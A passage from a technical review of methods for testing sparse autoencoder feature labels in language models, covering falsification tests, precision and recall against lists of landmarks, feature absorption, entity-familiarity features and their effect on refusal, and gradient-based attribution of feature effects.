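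Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when they have the same name. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, rather than as the share of correct answers. In its version of simulation, the scorer gives one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues used one per token. The paper's main conclusion is that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance in label scores.

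The mix of test cases also affects a label's score. EleutherAI has described a version of fuzzing with five correctly marked passages for every two incorrectly marked ones. A scorer that always answered "correct" would be right 71 percent of the time without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about similar structural shortcuts in evaluation data.

A high average interpretability score, even when measured fairly, is weak evidence that training an SAE has found concepts the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

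A low score doesn't show that a feature is unimportant, either. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6, because its effect on the output is much easier to describe than the text that activates it. The text that activates a feature that helps the model produce "Paris" could be equally hard to describe. Some components that carry information about Spain also have labels that don't mention it.

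### Trying to prove a label wrong

Most detection tests take the passages on which the feature is off from a random sample of text, which usually makes them too easy to rule out. Suppose a feature fires only on the Eiffel Tower but has the label "famous towers". Given 100 passages about the Eiffel Tower and 100 random ones, a scorer using this label could get every answer right, because random passages rarely mention a tower. If the tester replaced the random passages with 100 about Tokyo Tower, Blackpool Tower and the Tower of London, the scorer would get all of those wrong, and its accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 percent.

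In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) made the test harder by searching for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature off, and using them to try to falsify the label. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to fail to reflect that one feature may respond to several unrelated things. Their alternative describes a feature as a set of separate components and revises the description step by step, which improved the labels. The harder test also exposed biases in existing methods.

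Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, looked for counterexamples more actively. They inserted tokens associated with a feature into text that lacked the supposed concept, and used a language model to help write further counterexamples. They argue on theoretical grounds that an SAE may keep a stable cue that accompanies a behaviour and lose the more varied behaviour itself. A researcher might test an Eiffel Tower feature this way with a sentence about Gustave Eiffel's company building a bridge in Porto. If the feature fires as strongly on that sentence as on text about the tower, it probably represents the name "Eiffel".

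Researchers can also test a label by hand. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo feature. It did fire on division by zero, so it wasn't limited to typos. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

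These tests ruled out several narrower labels, but they didn't measure how often the feature fires when there is no error. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature fires on many things that aren't code errors, and that using it to detect errors would produce too many false positives. A few well-chosen examples can show that one label fits better than another without showing that either is accurate.

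For other features, Templeton and colleagues measured something close to precision. They gave Claude 3 Opus a rubric and asked it to rate how well the text at about 1,000 activations matched the label. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly all the strong activations were on text about the bridge, and some weaker ones were on text about other bridges and tourist attractions.

They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates when it should. Text written to match a label may be unrepresentative, and the feature may stand for something narrower than the label suggests. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each one. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) avoids relying on the label by generating new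 texts similar to those that activate a feature and counting how many also activate it. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features, so a larger SAE may have a more specific feature for a landmark, but that feature may miss more mentions of it.

### Comparing a feature with a list

If the label names a category of real things, a public list can replace the scorer's judgement. For "landmarks in Paris", Wikidata is a natural choice. Ferrando and colleagues used this public database of facts to separate entities a model could recall facts about from those it couldn't. A gazetteer or the city's official list of monuments would also work.

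Testers should decide what a label includes before looking at any activations, because someone who chooses the list afterwards can nearly always find one that fits. A list of Paris landmarks, for example, might or might not include the Palace of Versailles and the Grande Arche de la Défense, which are outside the city limits but appear under Paris in many guidebooks. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for "monuments and popular tourist attractions" whose strongest examples include the Louvre, the Alamo and the San Diego Zoo. The zoo counts as a success if the list includes tourist attractions, but as an error if it includes only monuments.

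The test then needs names from the list and near misses. A near miss for "landmarks in Paris" should share something with the real members:

- the country, such as the Basilica of Notre-Dame de Fourvière in Lyon
- the type of structure, such as Tokyo Tower
- the wording, such as Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal
- the word "Paris", such as the courthouse in Paris, Texas.

Each name goes into the same few sentences, which shouldn't hint at the location (for example, "We stopped at ___ on the way home"). The value to record is the activation at the last token of the name.

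Some place names are ambiguous. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero note in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo and that New Jersey has a Verona. Dropping such names is safest, because adding the region to identify the place gives the feature something else to respond to.

The test should also leave out any landmark that appeared in the passages used to write the label or choose the feature. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) shows how easily information used to choose features can also end up in the test. The study used the chapters of a biology textbook as an outside reference for features of a Gemma model. To remove features that respond to textbooks in general, it compared activations on the biology book with those on a history book and a geology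 book. The remaining features formed groups that matched the chapters. However, the filter had already used how strongly each feature concentrated in particular chapters, so the match is not fully independent.

Three numbers summarise the result:

precision = (members on which the feature fires) / (all names on which it fires)

recall = (members on which the feature fires) / (all members tested)

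base rate = (members tested) / (all names tested)

If precision is no higher than the base rate, knowing that the feature fired reveals nothing about whether the name belongs to the category.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose someone tests the "landmarks in Paris" feature on 400 names. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Names tested | Feature fires at all | Feature fires above half its maximum |
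|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in Paris | 100 | 72 | 60 |
| Landmarks elsewhere in France | 100 | 36 | 3 |
| Landmarks outside France | 200 | 12 | 0 |

The feature fires on the names of 120 landmarks, 72 of which are in Paris, so its precision is 60 percent. The test includes 100 Paris landmarks, so its recall is 72 percent, though with a sample that small the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 80 percent. Paris landmarks make up 25 percent of the test, so a landmark whose name activates the feature is 2.4 times as likely to be in Paris as one picked at random.

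Accuracy would be a poor summary here. Treating an activation as a "yes" gives the right answer for 324 of the 400 names, or 81 percent, but a feature that never fired would still score 75 percent.

Neither this label nor the broader "landmarks in France", considered because most of the errors are French, describes the feature well. The broader label has a precision of 90 percent, since 108 of the 120 names that activate the feature are in France. That is only 1.8 times the base rate, because half of all the names tested are in France, and recall falls to 54 percent. The feature fires on 72 percent of Paris landmarks, 36 percent of other French ones and 6 percent of foreign ones, and a good description would include all three figures.

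Above half its maximum activation, the feature fires on 60 Paris landmarks and only three others, so precision rises to 95 percent while recall falls to 60 percent. We can't tell from these counts whether the weak activations in the rest of France are the interference described earlier, or whether the feature responds to France in general and most strongly to Paris.

Precision also depends on how common the category is in the text, so a precision figure should be reported with the base rate. A quarter of the names in this test are of Paris landmarks. If the share were one in fifty and the feature fired on Paris landmarks and on the others at the same rates as before, precision would fall from 60 percent to about 8 percent, and from 95 percent to 55 percent for strong activations. These estimates are too pessimistic for ordinary text, where most landmarks outside Paris are easier to distinguish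 from Paris landmarks than the near misses in this test.

Some of the 28 misses may be less famous landmarks whose location the model never learned. The feature could fail to activate on these even if its label is right. Asking the model which city each landmark is in would show how many of the misses this explains.

### Whether every item on a list has a feature

Researchers can also start from a list and check how many of its items have a feature. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 for the boroughs of London. For each borough, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that ended with the borough's name and took the five features with the highest activations at the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any of the labels singled out the borough. If the item were the physicist Richard Feynman, a label about physicists of the mid-20th century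 would fail, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

In the largest SAE, which had 34 million features, this method found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Yet the model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many areas. The absence of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

The 60 percent figure measures labels as much as features. A borough would count as missing if its feature ranked sixth, or if the label said only "north London". The figure could also be too high, because a borough would count as found if the label named it but the feature missed most of its mentions.

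How often a name appears in text seems to explain much of the pattern. Templeton and colleagues examined 100 to 200 examples each of cities, chemical elements, animals and foods, and found that common ones were far more likely to have a feature. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fire. The largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so a landmark would need to appear about once in every 12 million tokens, or a little less often, to have an even chance. For a name that appears once in a billion tokens, they estimate that an SAE would need about a billion features that fire.

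A place without its own feature may still be identifiable from several other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. A search for one feature per place would miss this combination.

### Place features on a map

Because a gazetteer gives coordinates as well as names, researchers can use it to find geographical patterns that no label mentions. De Sabbata and colleagues took 20,343 populated places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states from GeoNames, a public gazetteer. They prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct with each place's name followed by its country, province or state, as in "Loughborough, England".

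To find out whether nearby places had similar activations, they used a statistic known as Moran's I:

I = (N / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a feature's activation for place i, x̄ is the average activation, N is the number of places, wᵢⱼ is a weight that is larger when places i and j are neighbours, and W is the sum of the weights. If high values occur near other high values and low values near other low values, most of the products are positive and I is well above zero. If values are scattered at random, I is close to zero.

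De Sabbata and colleagues counted a feature as spatially patterned if its Moran's I was at least 0.3 and statistically significant. In their SAE, 67 of the 32,768 features (0.2 percent) met this standard. But 99.53 percent of the features were zero for every place, so the 67 make up more than 40 percent of the about 154 features that fired at all.

One feature is high across southern Italy and low in the rest of Italy, Britain and the United States, although the prompts never mention southern Italy. Another is high in New York, London, Milan and other large cities. A third is high around both Venice and Liverpool. De Sabbata and colleagues point out that the two cities' shared history as ports doesn't explain why the feature is low around Genoa, which is also a port.

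The prompts could create some of these patterns. Places in the same Italian province are close together, and their prompts share the province's name. A feature that responded to the names of a dozen southern provinces would produce a convincing map of southern Italy. De Sabbata and colleagues expected the shared names to cause some similarity. Repeating the analysis without province names, using only places with unambiguous names, would show how much of the pattern remains.

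Their SAE also differs from the kind discussed so far in its input, which was the output of an attention step averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, rather than the residual stream at the last token of the name. They trained it on the same 20,343 places they later analysed, so it had fewer training examples than features. Up to 2,048 features could be active at once, but only about 154 ever fired, so the limit had no effect on the final result. They call the experiments preliminary, and the maps are better evidence that the model's activations contain geographic information than that a typical SAE would separate that information into features.

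### When a narrower feature takes over

A correct label can still have low recall if a more specific feature fires in place of the labelled one. Suppose an SAE has one feature for Paris landmarks and another for the Eiffel Tower. Both should fire on "Eiffel Tower", but training penalises active features, so the SAE can include the general Paris information in the Eiffel Tower feature's decoder direction and leave the Paris feature off. Researchers call this absorption. The Paris feature could then fire on dozens of minor landmarks but not on the Eiffel Tower.

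Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose several measures that help to detect this. The simplest is the probability that the general feature p is active when the more specific feature c is:

P(p active | c active)

In a sound hierarchy, this should be close to 1. They also describe a softer form of absorption, in which the general feature stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. They detect it by measuring the correlation between the two features' activations when the specific feature is on.

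They found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies in current SAEs, although the features provided some basis for sensible ones. They used SAEs trained on visual data, so the result doesn't show how often absorption affects place features in a language model. They also didn't compare the hierarchies with an outside taxonomy. Their measures test whether features are consistent with one another, so a hierarchy that put Big Ben under Paris could pass if the activations were consistent.

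In a landmark test, it helps to look at which landmarks the feature misses. If it misses mainly the best-known ones, and each of those activates a feature of its own, absorption is a likely explanation. Recall should then be calculated for the general feature and these more specific features together.

### What agreement with a record can show

Even perfect agreement with Wikidata would show only that the feature activates on the things its label describes, not that the model knows the fact or uses the feature to recall it. Many Paris landmarks have French names, so a feature that responded to French spelling could achieve high precision without any information about location. To help rule this out, the test can include Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal, where a feature for Paris landmarks should stay inactive, and Shakespeare and Company, a Paris bookshop with an English name, where it should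 activate.

The most informative names are those the model gets wrong. If it places a Lyon landmark in Paris and the Paris feature fires on the landmark's name, the feature matches the model's answer but not the record. Several cases like this would suggest that the feature follows what the model has learned and not just some property of the name, although the evidence would still be correlational.

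In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models that process the genes active in a cell much as a language model processes the words in a text. For each feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested whether they overlapped with known groups of genes in five biological databases more than expected by chance. At least one entry matched 52.4 percent of features in Geneformer and 31.0 percent in scGPT. He then tested these annotations by intervening on the features.

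Kendiukhov then chose 50 well-annotated features in each model, set them to zero one at a time, and compared the effect on the annotated genes with the effect on all others:

specificity = |change in output at annotated genes| / |change in output at other genes|

The median ratio was 2.36 in Geneformer, where 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. In scGPT the median was 0.98, and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes the difference largely to the scGPT run, in which he had to enter 1.0 for every gene because he no longer had the original measurements of gene activity. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the annotations are irrelevant in that model. The 2.36 also needs some caution, because a feature is most active at the genes its annotation was based on, so removing it will tend to change the output most at those genes.

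A harder test used laboratory data in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. If Geneformer had learned which genes control which others, reducing a controlling gene should affect features for its known targets. Reducing a gene's activity changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes tested. But of 48 controlling genes with targets listed in a database, only three produced a response that matched their targets. The database is incomplete, which may explain some of the failures. When Kendiukhov trained a new SAE on a wider range of cells, five genes passed, but none was among the original three.

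## Separating recognition of an entity from recall of facts about it

A feature can match a list of landmarks perfectly without holding any facts about them. A feature that activates on the words "the Eiffel Tower" could be responding to (1) the name, which is a particular string of tokens, (2) the tower itself, which a writer can also mention without naming it, or (3) the model's familiarity with the tower. A feature that responds to familiarity would also activate on Big Ben, LeBron James and anything else that is well known. None of these responses requires the feature to carry the tower's location.

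### Control prompts

To find out which one a feature responds to, a researcher needs prompts that separate them. The table gives predictions for four idealised features, assuming the model processes each prompt correctly.

| Prompt | Name feature | Eiffel Tower feature | Familiarity feature | Paris location feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "the Eiffel Tower" | on | on | on | on |
| Alias: "La Dame de Fer" | off | on | on | on |
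| Other language: "Эйфелева башня" | off | on | on | on |
| Description: "the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair" | off | on | uncertain | on |
| Misspelling: "the Eiffle Tower" | uncertain | on | uncertain | on |
| Second referent: "In Las Vegas we saw the Eiffel Tower" | on | off | on | off |
| Invented entity: "the Marlow Spire" | off | off | off | off |
| Other landmark in Paris: "the Louvre" | off | off | on | on |
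| Landmark elsewhere: "Big Ben" | off | off | on | off |

The last two rows separate familiarity from location, which the aliases and translations can't do. In the Las Vegas prompt, which refers to a replica on the Strip, the city has to come before the name, because otherwise the vector at "Tower" would be the same as for the original.

A feature's zero activation on an alias means little if the model has not learned the alias. GPT-2 small may never have learned that "La Dame de Fer" is a nickname for the Eiffel Tower, so it is worth testing this with a prompt first, or using a larger model.

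Descriptions are harder to interpret because no single token completes the name, and the model may not identify the tower until "Fair" or later. They can still work, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The description never named preeclampsia, but it activated features that fire most strongly on that word. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model stopped suggesting a question about visual disturbances, a sign of the condition, and suggested one about appetite instead. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a model's MLPs instead of reconstructing its residual stream.

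Invented names should resemble real ones in length and spelling. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish language models. With one of the two tokenizers, the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC (the AUC described earlier) of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Obscure real names are a useful addition because nobody made them up for the test.

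A familiarity feature that fires on an invented name isn't necessarily malfunctioning, since models sometimes claim to recognise such a name as a specific person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14 to 20 percent of invented names.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues, whose study of recall in Gemma 2 is discussed above, searched directly for familiarity features. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace, a film's director, a city's country and a song's artist. They had the model complete a sentence about each attribute and compared its answers with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it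 got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

They then read every SAE feature at the last token of each name and calculated how often it fired:

f_known = (known entities on which the feature fires) / (all known entities)

f_unknown = (unknown entities on which the feature fires) / (all unknown entities)

The separation scores are the differences between these two rates:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

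s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

A feature that fired on 80 percent of known entities and 10 percent of unknown ones would have an s_known of 0.7. To find features that worked for all kinds of entity, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

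The top known-entity feature fires on LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity feature fires on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It also fires on "Michael Joordan", although the name has only one extra letter and most readers would know who was meant.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after August 2024, which should have been too recent for the models to know. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature fired on 6 percent of the titles and the unknown-entity feature on 53 percent. The figures were 22 and 55 percent in Gemma 2 9B, and 13.4 and 76 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature fired more often in all three models, as expected, but in Gemma 2 2B at least 41 percent of the titles activated neither feature. If the unknown-entity feature doesn't fire,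 that is therefore poor evidence that the model knows a song.

Famous names are also easier to predict token by token, and the features might respond to this predictability. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found that the correlation between a feature's activation and the token's probability never exceeded 0.07. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features are rarely active. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.6 percent of tokens. If we treat it as either on or off, its correlation with probability would be only about 0.08 even if the tokens activating it were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The measured value was 0.067, so predictability could still explain part of what this feature responds to. For the unknown-entity feature in the same model, the correlation was zero.

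### From recognition to refusal

Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 but tested the features in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector.

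Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, for all four kinds of entity. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common. When the researchers altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. They also steered with ten random features at the same layers and strengths, because steering that strongly might change the answers whatever the direction. They concluded that the entity features have a causal effect on refusal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

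In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer. The feature got the model to answer without supplying any facts about him.

The features also affect how much the model attends to an entity's name during recall. In Gemma 2 2B, two of the attention heads that extract attributes, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. The tokens they promote include "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the reggae song "Boombastic". Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it.

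They used 100 prompts to compare each entity feature's average effect on attention across later heads with the effect of each of ten random features. The known-entity feature increased attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons in both Gemma models, and in seven of ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced attention significantly more in nine of ten.

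These results suggest that the features affect whether the model recalls facts, not that they contain those facts. The known-entity feature has the same decoder direction for San Francisco as for LeBron James, and its activation is a single number, so it can't specify which of thousands of birthplaces or countries to produce. "Clippers" and "Jamaican" have to come from the rest of the vector or from the weights of later layers. If the model needs this feature for recall, deleting it should affect facts about both LeBron James and the Eiffel Tower.

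The attention tests measured where the heads attended but not whether the answers became less accurate, so they don't show how much recall depends on the change in attention.

### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model generated an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activated this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also promoted declining.

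When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Boosting the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name apparently random sports, including chess. As with Wilson Brown, the intervention made the model answer without giving it the relevant facts to recall.

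The same thing can happen without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any inhibition, and none of the known-answer features was active. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and answered without recalling a paper he wrote.

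Some interventions didn't work as expected. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required feature values far above those in the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from the successes.

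### Recognising an entity and being able to answer

Whether a model can answer a question about an entity depends on what the question asks as well as on how familiar the entity is. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in general. They chose features using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. They then tested these features on two other sets of questions about passages, on equations with undefined variables, and on questions about celebrities. A typical celebrity question asks whether the model knows the age of either the actor Gerard Butler or Tania Scott, an unfamiliar name.

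On SQuAD, the best single features at layer 31 were about 80 percent accurate. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the whole residual-stream vector, reached about 90 percent, but neither method performed reliably on other datasets. A few of the features also did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but they performed poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. At layer 20, almost all of the features chosen on SQuAD failed on the celebrity questions. Heindrich and colleagues found good features for celebrities at that layer only by searching on the celebrity questions.

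Models therefore seem to use partly different features to detect that a passage lacks an answer and to recognise a famous name. A feature chosen with a test for one may not track the other, so a label such as "the model knows the answer" needs testing on more than one kind of question.

Evidence is mixed on whether SAEs contain a feature that marks wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73 when read just before the model began to answer. In ordinary text, it fires on statements such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it may represent missing information in general. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched all 32,768 features of an SAE for a different small model. One feature promoted "As", the word that opened the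 model's refusals, but no comparable feature marked its wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers tracked topic, phrasing and formatting.

Brzezinka found that a language model can apparently recognise people and still often get facts about them wrong. A linear probe separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in all four Polish models he tested, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. He also asked each model about 42 famous athletes, five times each, and counted the athletes for whom all five answers were correct by a fairly lenient standard. The count was 6 for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 33 for the largest, which has 11 billion.

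Telling famous people from invented ones is easy, so the near-perfect scores may hide differences between the models. Oddities in the invented names can't explain the result, however, because a simpler measure, the concentration of MLP activations, also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.97. Unfamiliarity also doesn't always lead to refusal. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, these models declined twice and hedged once.

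Some facts about a familiar entity are also much harder to recall than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that prominence improved models' knowledge of names much more than their knowledge of founding dates. Models wrongly answered 37 to 47 percent of questions about founding years, compared with under 1 percent of questions about capitals. The paper suggests that each fact has to appear often enough in the training text for a model to learn it, however famous the entity is. A feature that responds only to the Eiffel Tower's fame would be equally active for questions about its city and its opening year.

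### The same features at ordinary strength

Che and Li's *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) is the strongest challenge to the causal part of Ferrando and colleagues' account. They tested the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and reproduced the original findings. On 800 entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent.

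They then held the unknown-entity feature near the 95th percentile of its ordinary activations at the last token of the name. The refusal rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.2 to 4.2). Holding the feature at the level the original steering reached, which was higher than any they saw in normal use, raised the rate by 12 points. The feature can evidently influence refusal at high enough values, but it may contribute little in ordinary use.

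In a second test, Che and Li paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined the unknown-entity questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from each unknown-entity question into its partner reproduced 12 percent of this gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5 percent. Copying in the other direction removed 7 percent of the gap for the unknown-entity feature and 20 percent for the known-entity feature. None of the four effects was distinguishable from zero, although a test with 148 pairs could have missed a modest effect.

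The weakness may lie in the individual features rather than in the idea that familiarity affects refusal. Che and Li calculated the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown entities, which gives a single direction without using an SAE. Setting the vector's position along this direction to its known-entity value removed 61 percent of the gap in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B it removed only 7 percent, but the reverse change reproduced 89 percent of it. So familiarity information that affects refusal seems to be present at the name, even if one SAE feature captures little of it. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's 2026 replication in a Qwen model, where steering a single feature didn't improve the model's calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy).

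Their alias test bears most directly on recall. They asked 500 questions in two versions, one with an entity's common name and one with a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and increased the known-entity feature's activation. When they copied the whole residual-stream vector from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt, at the layer and token where they read the feature, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the feature's value, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The vector at that token therefore contained almost all of the common name's advantage, but copying this feature's value alone did not reproduce it.

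## Choosing which features to test: correlation scores and gradient estimates

In Che and Li's alias test, only an intervention could show how little the known-entity feature contributed. But an SAE has too many features to intervene on all of them. Deleting each of the 24,576 features in a GPT-2 small SAE on 100 prompts would take almost 2.5 million model runs. Skipping inactive features avoids most of those runs, but one widely used Gemma 2 2B SAE averages 41 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt may still leave a few hundred to test. Researchers therefore rank the features first and intervene on those near the top.

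### Scores that need only activations

The simplest score is a feature's average activation on prompts about the subject. Other scores compare its activation with an outcome, such as the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer:

- Correlation measures how closely the activation and the outcome rise and fall together across prompts.
- The class-mean difference is the feature's average activation on prompts with a high outcome minus its average on prompts with a low one.
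- The probe weight is the slope of a line fitted to predict the outcome from the activation.

For a single feature, the probe weight is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome and divided by the standard deviation of the activation. The weight and the correlation can rank features differently, because a feature whose activation barely varies can have a very large weight.

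All of these scores depend on which features are active together. On questions about Paris landmarks, features for French spelling, tourism and Paris itself will often fire together. Each will correlate with the answer "Paris", whether or not the model uses that feature to produce the answer.

### What one backward pass computes

Attribution estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define it as

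α = E[Δ · ∇F]

F is the model's output score, such as the log-probability of "Paris". The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which F changes with each entry of the residual stream. The edit Δ is the vector the intervention adds, and E is the average over prompts.

Deleting a feature with activation a and decoder direction d subtracts a·d from the model's activations at each token where the feature fires. Suppose an Eiffel Tower feature has activation 12 at "Tower" and is off elsewhere, and that the log-probability of "Paris" rises by 0.05 for each unit added along the feature's decoder direction. Deleting the feature is then predicted to change that log-probability by −12 × 0.05 = −0.6. If "Paris" had a probability of 60 percent, it should fall to about 33 percent, since e^(−0.6) is about 0.55.

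A backward pass works back through the layers from the output score, as in training but without updating the weights, and computes the gradient at every token at once. Multiplying that gradient by the SAE's decoder matrix gives the slope for every feature, so one forward and one backward pass per prompt are enough to rank all the SAE's features. Researchers call this attribution patching.

The ranking depends on the intervention. An inactive feature has zero attribution for deletion, because there is nothing to remove, but it can have a large attribution for steering.

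### Why observed activations do not fix the effect

Guo and colleagues prove that no score computed only from activations and outcomes can, in general, determine an intervention's effect. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies only along the directions in which their activations differ, and an intervention may move the activations in another direction.

The simplest case has two prompts, with activation vectors x₁ and x₂. Suppose v is a direction at right angles to x₂ − x₁, and we add t · v·(x − x₁) to the model's response, where t is any number. The added term is zero on both prompts, so every score based on those prompts stays the same. But steering one unit along v now changes the output by an extra t, which could be large, small or negative.

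In the prompts that Guo and colleagues analysed, more than 99.9 percent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the activations differed. This is partly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and the activations of eleven prompts can differ along at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. More prompts would cover more directions. The proof also places no limit on the slope of the model's response in the directions that the prompts don't cover, so a justified assumption about the response could narrow the possibilities. With access to the weights, neither extra prompts nor such an assumption is necessary, because the gradient gives the slope in every direction.

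### Three sources of the gap

A probe can also predict an intervention's effect: the prediction is the probe's slope multiplied by the average change the intervention makes to the quantity the probe reads. Guo and colleagues show that this prediction differs from the attribution by an exact combination of three terms.

One difference between probe and gradient results comes from curvature and is called the Stein residual. A probe fits a straight line across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. For example, if a feature takes only the values −1 and 1 and the output is its cube, the probe's line has slope 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points.

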